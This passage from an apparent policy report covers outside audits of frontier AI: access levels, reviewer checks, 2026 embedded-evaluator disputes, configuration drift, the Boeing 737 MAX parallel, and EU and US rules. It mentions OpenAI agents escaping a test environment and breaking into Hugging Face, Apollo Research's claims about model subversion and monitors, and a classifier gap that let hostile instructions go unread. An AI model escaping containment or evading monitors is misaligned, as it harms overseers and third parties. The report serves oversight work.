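| Level | Duration and rough cost | Documents and other access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
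|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Written statements about training, an overview of safeguards, an organisation chart; black-box access to several versions | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
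| 2. Moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Safety cases, decision records, incident reports, samples of logs and training data; grey-box access, interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of tests, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | A safety case with full supporting detail, all training data, internal messages about safety; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
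| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

In this scheme, auditors receive more documentation as their access increases, and the added access gives them more ways to test it. At the first level, they accept most of what the company tells them. At the second, they get the unredacted safety case and check most or all of it against evidence they gather themselves.

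Brundage and colleagues thought the first level was achievable immediately, expected the second to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought the upper two were not yet feasible. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. The lists of what each level can detect are expert judgements, because nobody had run all four levels on the same company and compared the results. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Despite these limitations, the scheme requires auditors to state what a review could have missed.

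### Assurance checklists

An assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that a reviewer asks the developer to confirm in writing, is one of the easiest ways to get information that documents leave out. OpenAI answered one when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. Sato, a METR staff member, said in an online comment that the published report omitted some details of the checklist and its specific wording, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions, and thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review the text because METR had not intended the report as a formal oversight document.

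Without the wording of the questions, readers have a harder time judging how much the answers ruled out. "Did you train the model on its written reasoning?" and "Did you intend to train the model on its written reasoning?" might both get a truthful "no" from a company that did so by accident. OpenAI's accidental grading of several later models shows that this can happen. Anthropic's first answer to METR on the same subject also needed correction.

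A checklist is more useful if each answer includes who gave it, how that person knows, and what record would prove it wrong. A reviewer can follow up on an answer like "No, according to the head of training, who checked the reward code for all 14 training runs on 3 November", but not on a bare "no", although even that puts the company on record.

### Checks a reviewer can make

Rerunning a sample of the developer's tests is the most direct check on its results. Suppose the coding agent's test report lists 5,000 harmful releases, of which the classifier missed 50. A reviewer who reruns a random 1,000 of them should see about ten misses. If the report were right, twenty or more misses would occur less than 1% of the time, so that result would give the reviewer good reason to suspect that the configuration differs from the one originally tested or that the original count was wrong. The reviewer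 has to choose the sample, because a developer could pick tests it knows the system will pass.

Rerunning a small sample of tests can catch widespread errors in a test report. If 5% of the results are wrong, 59 random reruns have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, by the same calculation used to bound the charity agent's leak rate. This assumes that each rerun clearly confirms or contradicts the original result. Reruns won't reveal tests that the developer ran but never reported, so the reviewer also needs a dated list of every test run, preferably one that the testing software produces automatically.

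Next, the reviewer checks whether the deployed version is the one they reviewed. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes if anyone alters even one character. The reviewer can calculate hashes for the model's weights and settings during the review, then watch someone calculate them again on the computers that serve users. The reviewer needs to watch because a developer could otherwise supply the old codes. Where reviewers can't reach those computers, Brundage and colleagues suggest a statistical signature, which identifies a model from patterns in its outputs.

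Outside reviewers can easily check some settings once they are documented. Suppose the documentation says the system holds any command that scores above 0.8, and the reviewed classifier gives a harmless command a score of 0.9. If the live system runs that command, someone may have raised the threshold, for example to 0.95. This test needs only black-box access, but a reviewer must know the documented threshold to interpret the result. The result may also change within a week if the company changes the system.

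A reviewer can also trace a scenario through the logs. For the coding agent, the reviewer could plant a hostile instruction in a test copy of the repository and follow what happens, using the logged times. Suppose the workspace starts the harmful command at 14:03:11, the classifier orders a hold at 14:03:12, and the alert goes out a second later. The block and the alert both exist, as the design description says, but the block came too late to prevent the command from running.

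Reviewers can also find a similar fault without a trial, by comparing counts in the log. According to the design description, every command goes through the classifier. If the log for one day contains 200,000 commands that ran and only 199,400 scores, at least 600 commands ran without a check. Reviewers should also confirm that the agent can't edit its own log.

Documents and logs leave out a lot that people know, so reviewers should interview the engineer who made an important decision. They could ask which missed commands the engineer looked at before choosing the threshold of 0.95, and what would justify changing it back. These questions reveal more than asking whether the threshold is safe, which invites a simple yes. If the answers don't match Decision 14, either the record or the engineer's memory is wrong. Asking what else in the company uses the same model might also bring up the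 infrastructure team's older agent, which appears in none of the documents. People speak less freely in front of a manager, so reviewers should try to hold interviews in private.

METR combined several of these sources for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. It received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interview answers from key employees. Existing materials have a clear advantage over answers because nobody wrote them to satisfy a reviewer.

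### What reviewers got in 2026

The terms developers offered in 2026 varied widely. Some of the most restrictive applied after a serious incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In July, METR had published a list of questions that outside investigations of such behaviour should answer, with the access they might require. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation that followed. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

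Agreeing on questions in advance protects a company from an open-ended search, but it keeps investigators from following up on anything unexpected. Without access to the main model, they couldn't test an explanation by recreating the situation to see whether the model did the same thing, but they could still examine records of what had happened.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. That is roughly 140 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

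Readers could see only part of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

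Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to weigh it. This makes the redactions a greater loss to readers, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently. If the evidence had clearly supported one interpretation, readers would have lost only the chance to confirm METR's conclusion.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader terms, which gave a METR team employee-like access without a company veto over its reports. Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues came under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to block publication or cut any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and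 the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but such a right can influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it.

OpenAI's November pilots were narrower. Transluce, one of the participants, has published its terms in unusual detail. From early December, its staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' full written reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff involved and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

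The most important limits on publication are that OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information and that Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second limit could keep an important finding from the public entirely, since an internal model may have broader permissions and fewer safeguards than a public product. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access.

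Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI shows how much a review depends on its agreed scope. Apollo Research argued in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that a developer must be able to make four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect reasoning about it. Apollo Research planned the pilot around the same four areas. Checking the claim about internal use, for example, requires logs from across the company.

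By early December, Apollo and OpenAI openly disagreed about the pilot's scope. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), other researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Outsiders can't judge the dispute without the text of the agreement. If Meinke is right, the pilot could check at most part of the claim about training and would leave the claim about internal use almost entirely unchecked.

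NPR also found the pilot programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme falls short of that pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI set it up voluntarily.

### Disputes over publication

Some of these arguments took place in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Both companies had publicly promised reviewers editorial independence the month before. The ideas discussed included having company employees watch the reviewers at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

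Stan (2026) reports the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that reviewers it had worked with before decided on their own methods, findings and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, usually removed only secret details, and let reviewers disclose when it had made large cuts. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on from the stricter demands.

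The account of the talks comes from unnamed people, and the positions changed within days, but the companies' own statements confirm that reviewers' rights differ. Two reports on the same developer could therefore look equally independent even if the company had approved one of them line by line. Readers need to know the publication terms before relying much on either.

### Trade secrets and security

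Developers have good reasons to limit what reviewers see. A training method that took years to develop may fit on one page, and a company can't take it back once a rival has read it. Reviewers often work with a developer's competitors too. METR is embedded at Anthropic and is also one of the four assessors in OpenAI's pilot. Reviewers can carry ideas from one company to another without meaning to. A leak could also make AI more dangerous by helping a less careful developer catch up.

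Thieves could also steal AI companies' secrets by breaking into reviewers' computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and systematically probed its systems in May. The probing included a failed attempt to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but treated both incidents as near misses. A small nonprofit that held the secrets of several AI companies would be an even more attractive target.

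Publishing safety information can also help attackers. The coding agent's classifier once read only the first 2,000 characters of each command, and a public report of this would have shown attackers where to hide a harmful instruction. Logs also contain customers' private data. Limiting reviewers to black-box access would not remove the risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use even that access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities.

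A secure reading room deals with much of this because reviewers work on the developer's premises and computers, so the documents never reach their own systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest restricting the most sensitive material to part of the review team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's pilots use a secure on-site environment and include periods during which assessors can't take certain other work. With these measures, a thief would gain much less by attacking METR's own systems. However, reviewers would still remember what they read, and those using a developer's computers may reasonably wonder whether the company can see what they are investigating.

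A company can redact a secret narrowly, without hiding the conclusion that depends on it. For example, a public report on the coding agent could have stated that the classifier did not examine every command in full, and left out the figure of 2,000 until the company had fixed the problem. Reviewers can also assess the redactions themselves. METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions on criteria that included their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons.

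Narrow redaction works less well when reviewers need the confidential information itself as evidence. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that valuable intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a clear case, because data about computing power and research progress would interest a competitor for the same reason it interested METR.

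In such cases, reviewers can at least tell the public what is missing. METR, Transluce and Apollo Research have all secured some right to do this, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". But METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the secret. It also helps to give the full report to a body that can act on it. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is still part of OpenAI's own governance. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports, at their third assurance level, to an oversight body that can also inspect the audit itself.

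When reviewers have to withhold evidence, it helps to say which conclusions depend on it, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust. For the coding agent, reviewers might write, "We saw the classifier's miss rates at four thresholds, but the company has asked us not to publish those rates. They are our main reason for accepting a threshold of 0.8. Our finding that the agent can delete billing records only by releasing code doesn't depend on them."

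## Keeping the documents true when the system changes

Documents that are accurate when reviewers check them against the live system may be wrong by the next morning. Configuration drift is the difference that develops between the configuration reviewers examined and the one users receive, as people keep changing the system. It can occur even when each change is small and properly authorised and the model stays the same.

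A new calendar tool would give the charity's agent another way to leak donor records, because invitations to outsiders can contain notes. A looser output filter would miss more leaks than the tested one did. A new routing rule could send simple requests to an older model that nobody reviewed. With a longer memory, the agent could read a hostile instruction on Monday and act on it on Friday, when a filter that screens only new messages would find nothing wrong.

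### One new permission

Suppose the improved coding agent keeps its model, classifier and release checker. An engineer then lets the workspace's access key edit the billing database, so that the agent can correct duplicate invoices without releasing new code. This takes one line in a settings file, but it affects documents throughout the review:

| Document | What it contained | After the change |
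|---|---|---|
| Permissions view | The key can release code to the billing service and read the customer database | Wrong, because the key can now delete billing records |
| Components view | Every route to the billing records passes through both safeguards | Wrong, because database commands bypass the release checker |
| Planted-instruction scenario | Results of trials with harmful releases | Incomplete without trials of direct deletions |
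| Honest-mistake scenario | The agent confuses production data with test data | More dangerous, because one mistaken command can delete the records |
| Decision 14 | An estimate of 20 destructive commands a day, from past incidents | Doubtful, because the incidents happened before the agent had this permission |
| Claim 1 | The agent can delete billing records only by releasing code | False |
| Claims 2 and 3 | Each safeguard misses at most 1 in 100 harmful releases | Still true, but irrelevant to direct deletions |

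The safety case's top claim is also still true, but it is misleading because it limits only how often a harmful release reaches the billing service, and a command that deletes records directly is not a release. Only Claim 1 connected that limit to the safety of the records. The classifier is the only safeguard on the new route. Even if it recognises direct deletions as reliably as it recognises harmful releases, it will miss 1 in 100 of them, compared with the 1 in 10,000 that the company claimed for releases.

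Decision 14 wouldn't prompt anyone to reconsider the threshold either, because its conditions for doing so are a new model or a doubled workload, and neither has happened.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A similar failure occurred during the development of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabiliser on the aircraft's tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

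MCAS had become much more powerful during development. The US House Transportation Committee found that the original design acted only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots reported poor handling near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. Managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

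Boeing did not update its safety assessment of the 737 MAX's MCAS software when the software's requirements changed. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, Boeing analysed failures using Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that an update was unnecessary because it had concluded that high speed was the critical case.

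Boeing also left the expansion to low speeds out of its certification plans and some of the other documents it gave the FAA. Many of these were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread across several. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and it came too late to influence the design. Important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal records. Boeing noted in one of them that when a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, the result was catastrophic. It never shared this with the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

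Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the expansion on numerous occasions, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. Both this and the investigators' account may be true. AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the staff who approve pilot training said they did not. The documents that other reviewers relied on did not yet reflect the change.

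After the first crash, the FAA concluded in a draft review that an independent reviewer could not have worked effectively from the safety assessment alone, yet it found no "noncompliances". An outside reviewer therefore can't treat compliance with a documentation rule as proof that the documents are adequate.

### What the investigators recommended

Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers describe any change in a system's function as early as possible, whatever its initial hazard rating. They also wanted the FAA to reject descriptions scattered across several documents and to require a safety assessment of the complete function, including the parts that hadn't changed.

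The unchanged parts mattered because the rules for modified aircraft covered only the changes and the areas they affected. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not alter it, so it fell outside the reassessment even though MCAS relied on it. The team therefore wanted reviews to include "areas affecting a change" too. Similarly, the coding agent's new permission doesn't alter the classifier, but it makes the classifier the only protection on one route to the billing records.

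The FAA has been slow to revise its rules. In mid-2026, the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office still listed its recommendation to update the rule on modified aircraft as open.

### How far the comparison goes

Boeing's change and the coding agent's new permission both gave a system more power than its safety argument allowed for. Boeing itself had judged that its change needed no new analysis, so a rule that requires new documents only when the developer considers a change important would have failed.

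The comparison with MCAS is weaker on predicting what a change will do. MCAS was ordinary software, so anyone with its settings could calculate its effect, whereas developers can find out how a learned model will use a new permission only by testing it. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, after about 1.1 degrees of movement. The original limit was 0.6 degrees per activation. With the later limit of 2.5 degrees, a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face the full movement, which took MCAS just over nine seconds.

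AI developers also work much faster than aircraft manufacturers, but haste doesn't explain Boeing's outdated assessment, because more than eleven months passed between the redesign and certification. An accurate document would not have made MCAS safe by itself. The review team believed greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but this is a judgement about what people would have done with the information.

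### Linking documents to a configuration

To keep documents accurate, a developer first needs a precise way to identify the version of the system they describe. The developer can keep a single list of every model version, instruction, tool, permission, threshold and routing rule, calculate a cryptographic hash of the list, and include that hash in each document. Matching the live system to the documents for a review takes one check, but keeping them matched means having a program repeat the comparison every time something changes. Permissions are often stored in a cloud provider's settings rather than with the code, so the program has to collect them from there.

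The hash shows that something has changed, but not which conclusions are affected. To identify those, the developer has to record what each claim depends on, including settings, decisions, tests and other claims. When an item changes, a program marks every claim that depends on it, directly or through other claims, as unconfirmed. Boeing lacked links of this kind. It recorded assumptions about MCAS separately from the requirements, and the review team found no obvious process for checking that the assumptions remained valid.

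Claims that something is impossible need special care. Claim 1, for example, holds only if no other permission lets the agent delete billing records. If the company links the claim only to the permission for releasing code, adding a different permission won't mark the claim for review. The company has to link it to the complete list of permissions, so that any addition marks it for review.

The developer and reviewers should also agree beforehand on events that require a new review. For the coding agent, these might be:

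- a new tool, permission, source of input or routing rule
- a change in what a safeguard receives, or a threshold outside an agreed range
- a new version of any model, including one that a supplier replaces without changing its name
- a test result or incident that contradicts a claim
- twenty smaller changes since the last full review

The last event is included because small changes add up. The review team found that the FAA's process handled individual changes to the 737 effectively, but not their cumulative effects.

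Reviewers can use the growth scenarios from a utility tree to do some of the work before the system changes. If someone had asked what would happen when the coding agent needed to edit billing records directly, reviewers would have noticed that the release checker doesn't check edits made that way. They could have required a limit on deletions before any engineer needed the permission in a hurry.

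### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for approving some changes to AI medical devices before they happen. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things, which would translate to the coding agent like this:

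| Part of the plan | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| The planned modifications | Set the classifier's threshold anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85, or retrain the classifier without changing what it receives |
| The method for developing, validating and implementing them | Run both safeguards on 30,000 new harmful releases and proceed only if none passes both. Use the new version for 5% of tasks for a week, and restore the old one if it causes an incident. |
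| An assessment of their impact | A lower threshold lengthens the review queue, while a higher one misses more harmful releases. Retraining may give the two safeguards the same blind spots. |

The plan has to be specific enough for a reviewer to tell whether it covers a given change. An entry such as "expand the agent's permissions as needed" would allow almost anything, and nobody could test it in advance. A plan for MCAS that covered only high speeds would have excluded the low-speed version, regardless of how important Boeing considered the change.

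Some changes still need a new application. The FDA guidance covers when one is required, along with manufacturers' duties on labelling and quality systems (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The FDA's approach suits some parts of an AI system better than others. A device that looks for fractures in X-rays has one job, so its manufacturer can measure whether a new version does it as well as the old one. The same is true of the coding agent's classifier. But the agent's own model handles many kinds of tasks, and a new version may do better in every planned test yet behave worse in a situation nobody tested. Replacing that model should therefore normally lead to a new review. The FDA can also refuse to let a manufacturer sell a device, whereas an outside reviewer of an AI system may have only the powers its contract gives it.

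### Keeping up with frequent updates

Developers may object that their systems change too fast to keep such documents up to date. Brundage and colleagues accept that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and its software and people start using the system differently. Even new models arrive quickly. Anthropic's Opus line went from version 4 in 2025 to version 4.6 by early 2026, with at least two versions in between. Settings can change far more often, though developers rarely publish how often.

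If each change to the coding agent has a 2% chance of making some claim in its safety case false, the chance that every claim still holds after *n* changes is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half at the 35th change. A company that makes two changes a day would reach that point in less than three weeks, about as long as a short review takes.

This is a good reason not to repeat the whole review after every change. Brundage and colleagues propose occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. They also propose reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring of the rest. For the coding agent, a program could compare the live settings with the approved list every few minutes, provided the agent can't edit the program or the list.

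Comparing settings won't reveal a change in behaviour, so the company also needs regular tests. Suppose it runs 500 new harmful releases past the classifier each day and investigates if 12 or more get through. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 4%, the test would catch this on about 98% of days. If the rate stayed at 1%, there would be a false alarm about twice a year. Daily tests would take much longer to detect a change in the small rate at which both safeguards fail together, on which the safety case depends. Even if that rate rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, only one test release would get past both safeguards every two days on average.

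Reviewers can also approve a range of configurations, as in the FDA's plans, but testing the whole range can take many trials. If five settings can each be high or low, there are 32 combinations. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials per combination, or almost 960,000 in total. The company could test only the least safe combination, but it would have to show which one that is. Settings can interact, as with the battlefield radio, which could handle more soldiers or more missions but not both.

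For everything else, a conclusion can expire. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met. This protects people only if expiry has a consequence. For example, the coding agent's company could make its production key work only with an approved configuration. An unapproved change would then cut off the agent's access to the billing service until someone restored the old settings or reviewers accepted the new ones. In the meantime, an engineer would have to make any urgent repairs.

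## What laws and voluntary agreements make developers hand over

An expired conclusion matters only if someone has the power to act on it, and outside reviewers of AI systems have mostly had only the power their contracts with developers gave them. A law can go further by requiring a developer to write a document and giving a particular reader the right to see it. As of December 2026, few rules do both. The European Union requires the most detailed documents, but they go to public authorities. The main US bill would give outside reviewers broad access to a developer's records but would not require anyone to write a design description.

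### The EU's technical file for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest documentation duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 11 requires the provider to write a technical file with the contents listed in Annex IV before selling such a system, and to keep the file up to date.

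Much of Annex IV matches what an architecture reviewer would ask for. Point 2(b) covers the system's general logic and its key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. Point 2(c) covers the architecture, including how the software components feed into one another. The provider must also describe human oversight, cybersecurity and any changes planned in advance, and include signed and dated test reports.

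Annex IV also mentions tradeoffs, which is rare in AI rules. Point 2(b) requires providers to document their decisions about tradeoffs between technical solutions for meeting the Act's requirements, for example between accuracy and resistance to attack. It doesn't expressly require them to list rejected options or give measurements at other settings. A provider could write only that it chose a threshold to balance missed dangers against checking time, which wouldn't let a reader redo the calculation behind a choice like Decision 14.

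The testing rules come fairly close to requiring a response measure. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. But providers don't have to tie each threshold to a specific event and set of conditions, as a scenario would.

Public authorities are the file's main readers. The provider keeps it for ten years and hands it over when an authority makes a reasoned request. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to read the file before the system goes on sale. Some biometric systems need a check by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a member state. The notified body examines the technical file, can see training and test data, and can access the trained model as a last resort. An independent evaluator outside this procedure has no right to see the file, the data or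 the model.

The original start date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on those two dates in May 2026. So if a reviewer finds no Annex IV file in December 2026, the developer may not yet be required to have one.

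Neither the charity's email agent nor the coding agent would normally count as high-risk, because answering questions about donors and repairing billing software are not among the listed uses. The company could therefore give its coding agent the power to delete every customer's billing records without having to write an Annex IV file.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into many products. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep the documentation listed in Annex XI. Those with older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

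Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers to document the training process, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, and the computing power used. Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also describe their adversarial testing and provide evaluation results with the criteria and metrics used. They must describe the system's architecture only "where applicable", so a developer could argue that its filters and tools are separate from the model and leave them out.

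The developer gives this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of information, listed in Annex XII, which excludes evaluation results. If the coding agent's company bought its model from a supplier, Annex XII would not entitle it to the test results needed for its own safety case.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a Model Report when they release a model with systemic risk. Measure 7.1 requires a high-level description of the model's architecture and behaviour. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification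 would no longer hold.

Measure 7.2 is the closest thing to a required safety case in the current rules for AI. The part about failure conditions would be especially useful if developers wrote it precisely. For the coding agent, one condition would be gaining any new way to change billing records. With that condition written down, it would have been clear that the new database permission invalidated the argument.

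Under the Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report. Signatories must normally also bring in outside evaluators and give them suitable access to the model, but the Code does not require signatories to show them the report. The evaluators' findings go into the report under Measure 7.4. Evaluators may therefore never see the argument that relies on their tests, and so be unable to object if it overstates their results. The public gets at most a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

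### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes how they set risk thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors and decide whether to release a model. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outsiders took part. They must also send confidential summaries of the risks from models used inside the company to California's Office of Emergency Services. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

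New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups the New York and California laws with Illinois's SB 315 as closely related statutes on frontier safety.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit or give outside assessors any documents beyond those the public can read. It also doesn't require developers to describe the system around the model. A developer could comply by publishing its thresholds and naming its safeguards, and readers still couldn't tell whether a classifier checks a command before or after the command runs.

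### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal for outside review is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It would create two kinds of reviewer:

| | Compliance auditor | Independent verification organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers must hire one | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
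| Main question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Access | All materials, records, staff and systems that the audit reasonably requires | The same, with nothing redacted |

The verification organisation would need a federal licence. It would send its report to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings before the official saw them. The report would have to describe any material limit on the reviewer's access. The public would get a redacted copy with an explanation of the redactions, and officials could challenge any redactions that seemed too broad. These rules would settle several questions that developers and reviewers now negotiate in their embedded-assessment agreements.

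The bill also covers findings that become outdated. If a verification organisation decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because a model has changed materially, it would have seven days to report this. A developer would have to publish a new transparency report after a "substantial modification", which can include adding a feature if that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The Commerce Department would set the criteria, so a developer could not decide for itself that a change needed no new analysis, as Boeing did with MCAS.

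However, a right of access covers only what the developer already has. A compliance auditor sent to the battlefield contractor would have been entitled only to two pages of diagrams and some interviews with the people who drew them. The bill does not require developers to write a design description, specific scenarios or a record of rejected alternatives. But it lets the Commerce Department prescribe formats for the required reports and directs it to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so regulations could fill some of this gap.

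A developer could also make access awkward to use by forbidding compliance auditors to take notes or copy documents, and by making them read everything on its premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but the worst flaw in the coding agent's design appears only when someone follows one route through several views, which few people could do reliably from memory.

Judging whether safeguards are adequate is even harder. Under the bill, they are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A reviewer would need evidence about benefits, which design documents rarely contain, and would have to weigh a more useful product against a small chance of many deaths. The bill leaves much of this value judgement to a private organisation that the developer has hired.

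The bill is still far from becoming law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. In November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the revision's full text was not yet public. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again.

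*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two rivals to FRONTIER. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three.

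### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The commitments cover some of the same issues Congress is debating. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms less generously as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

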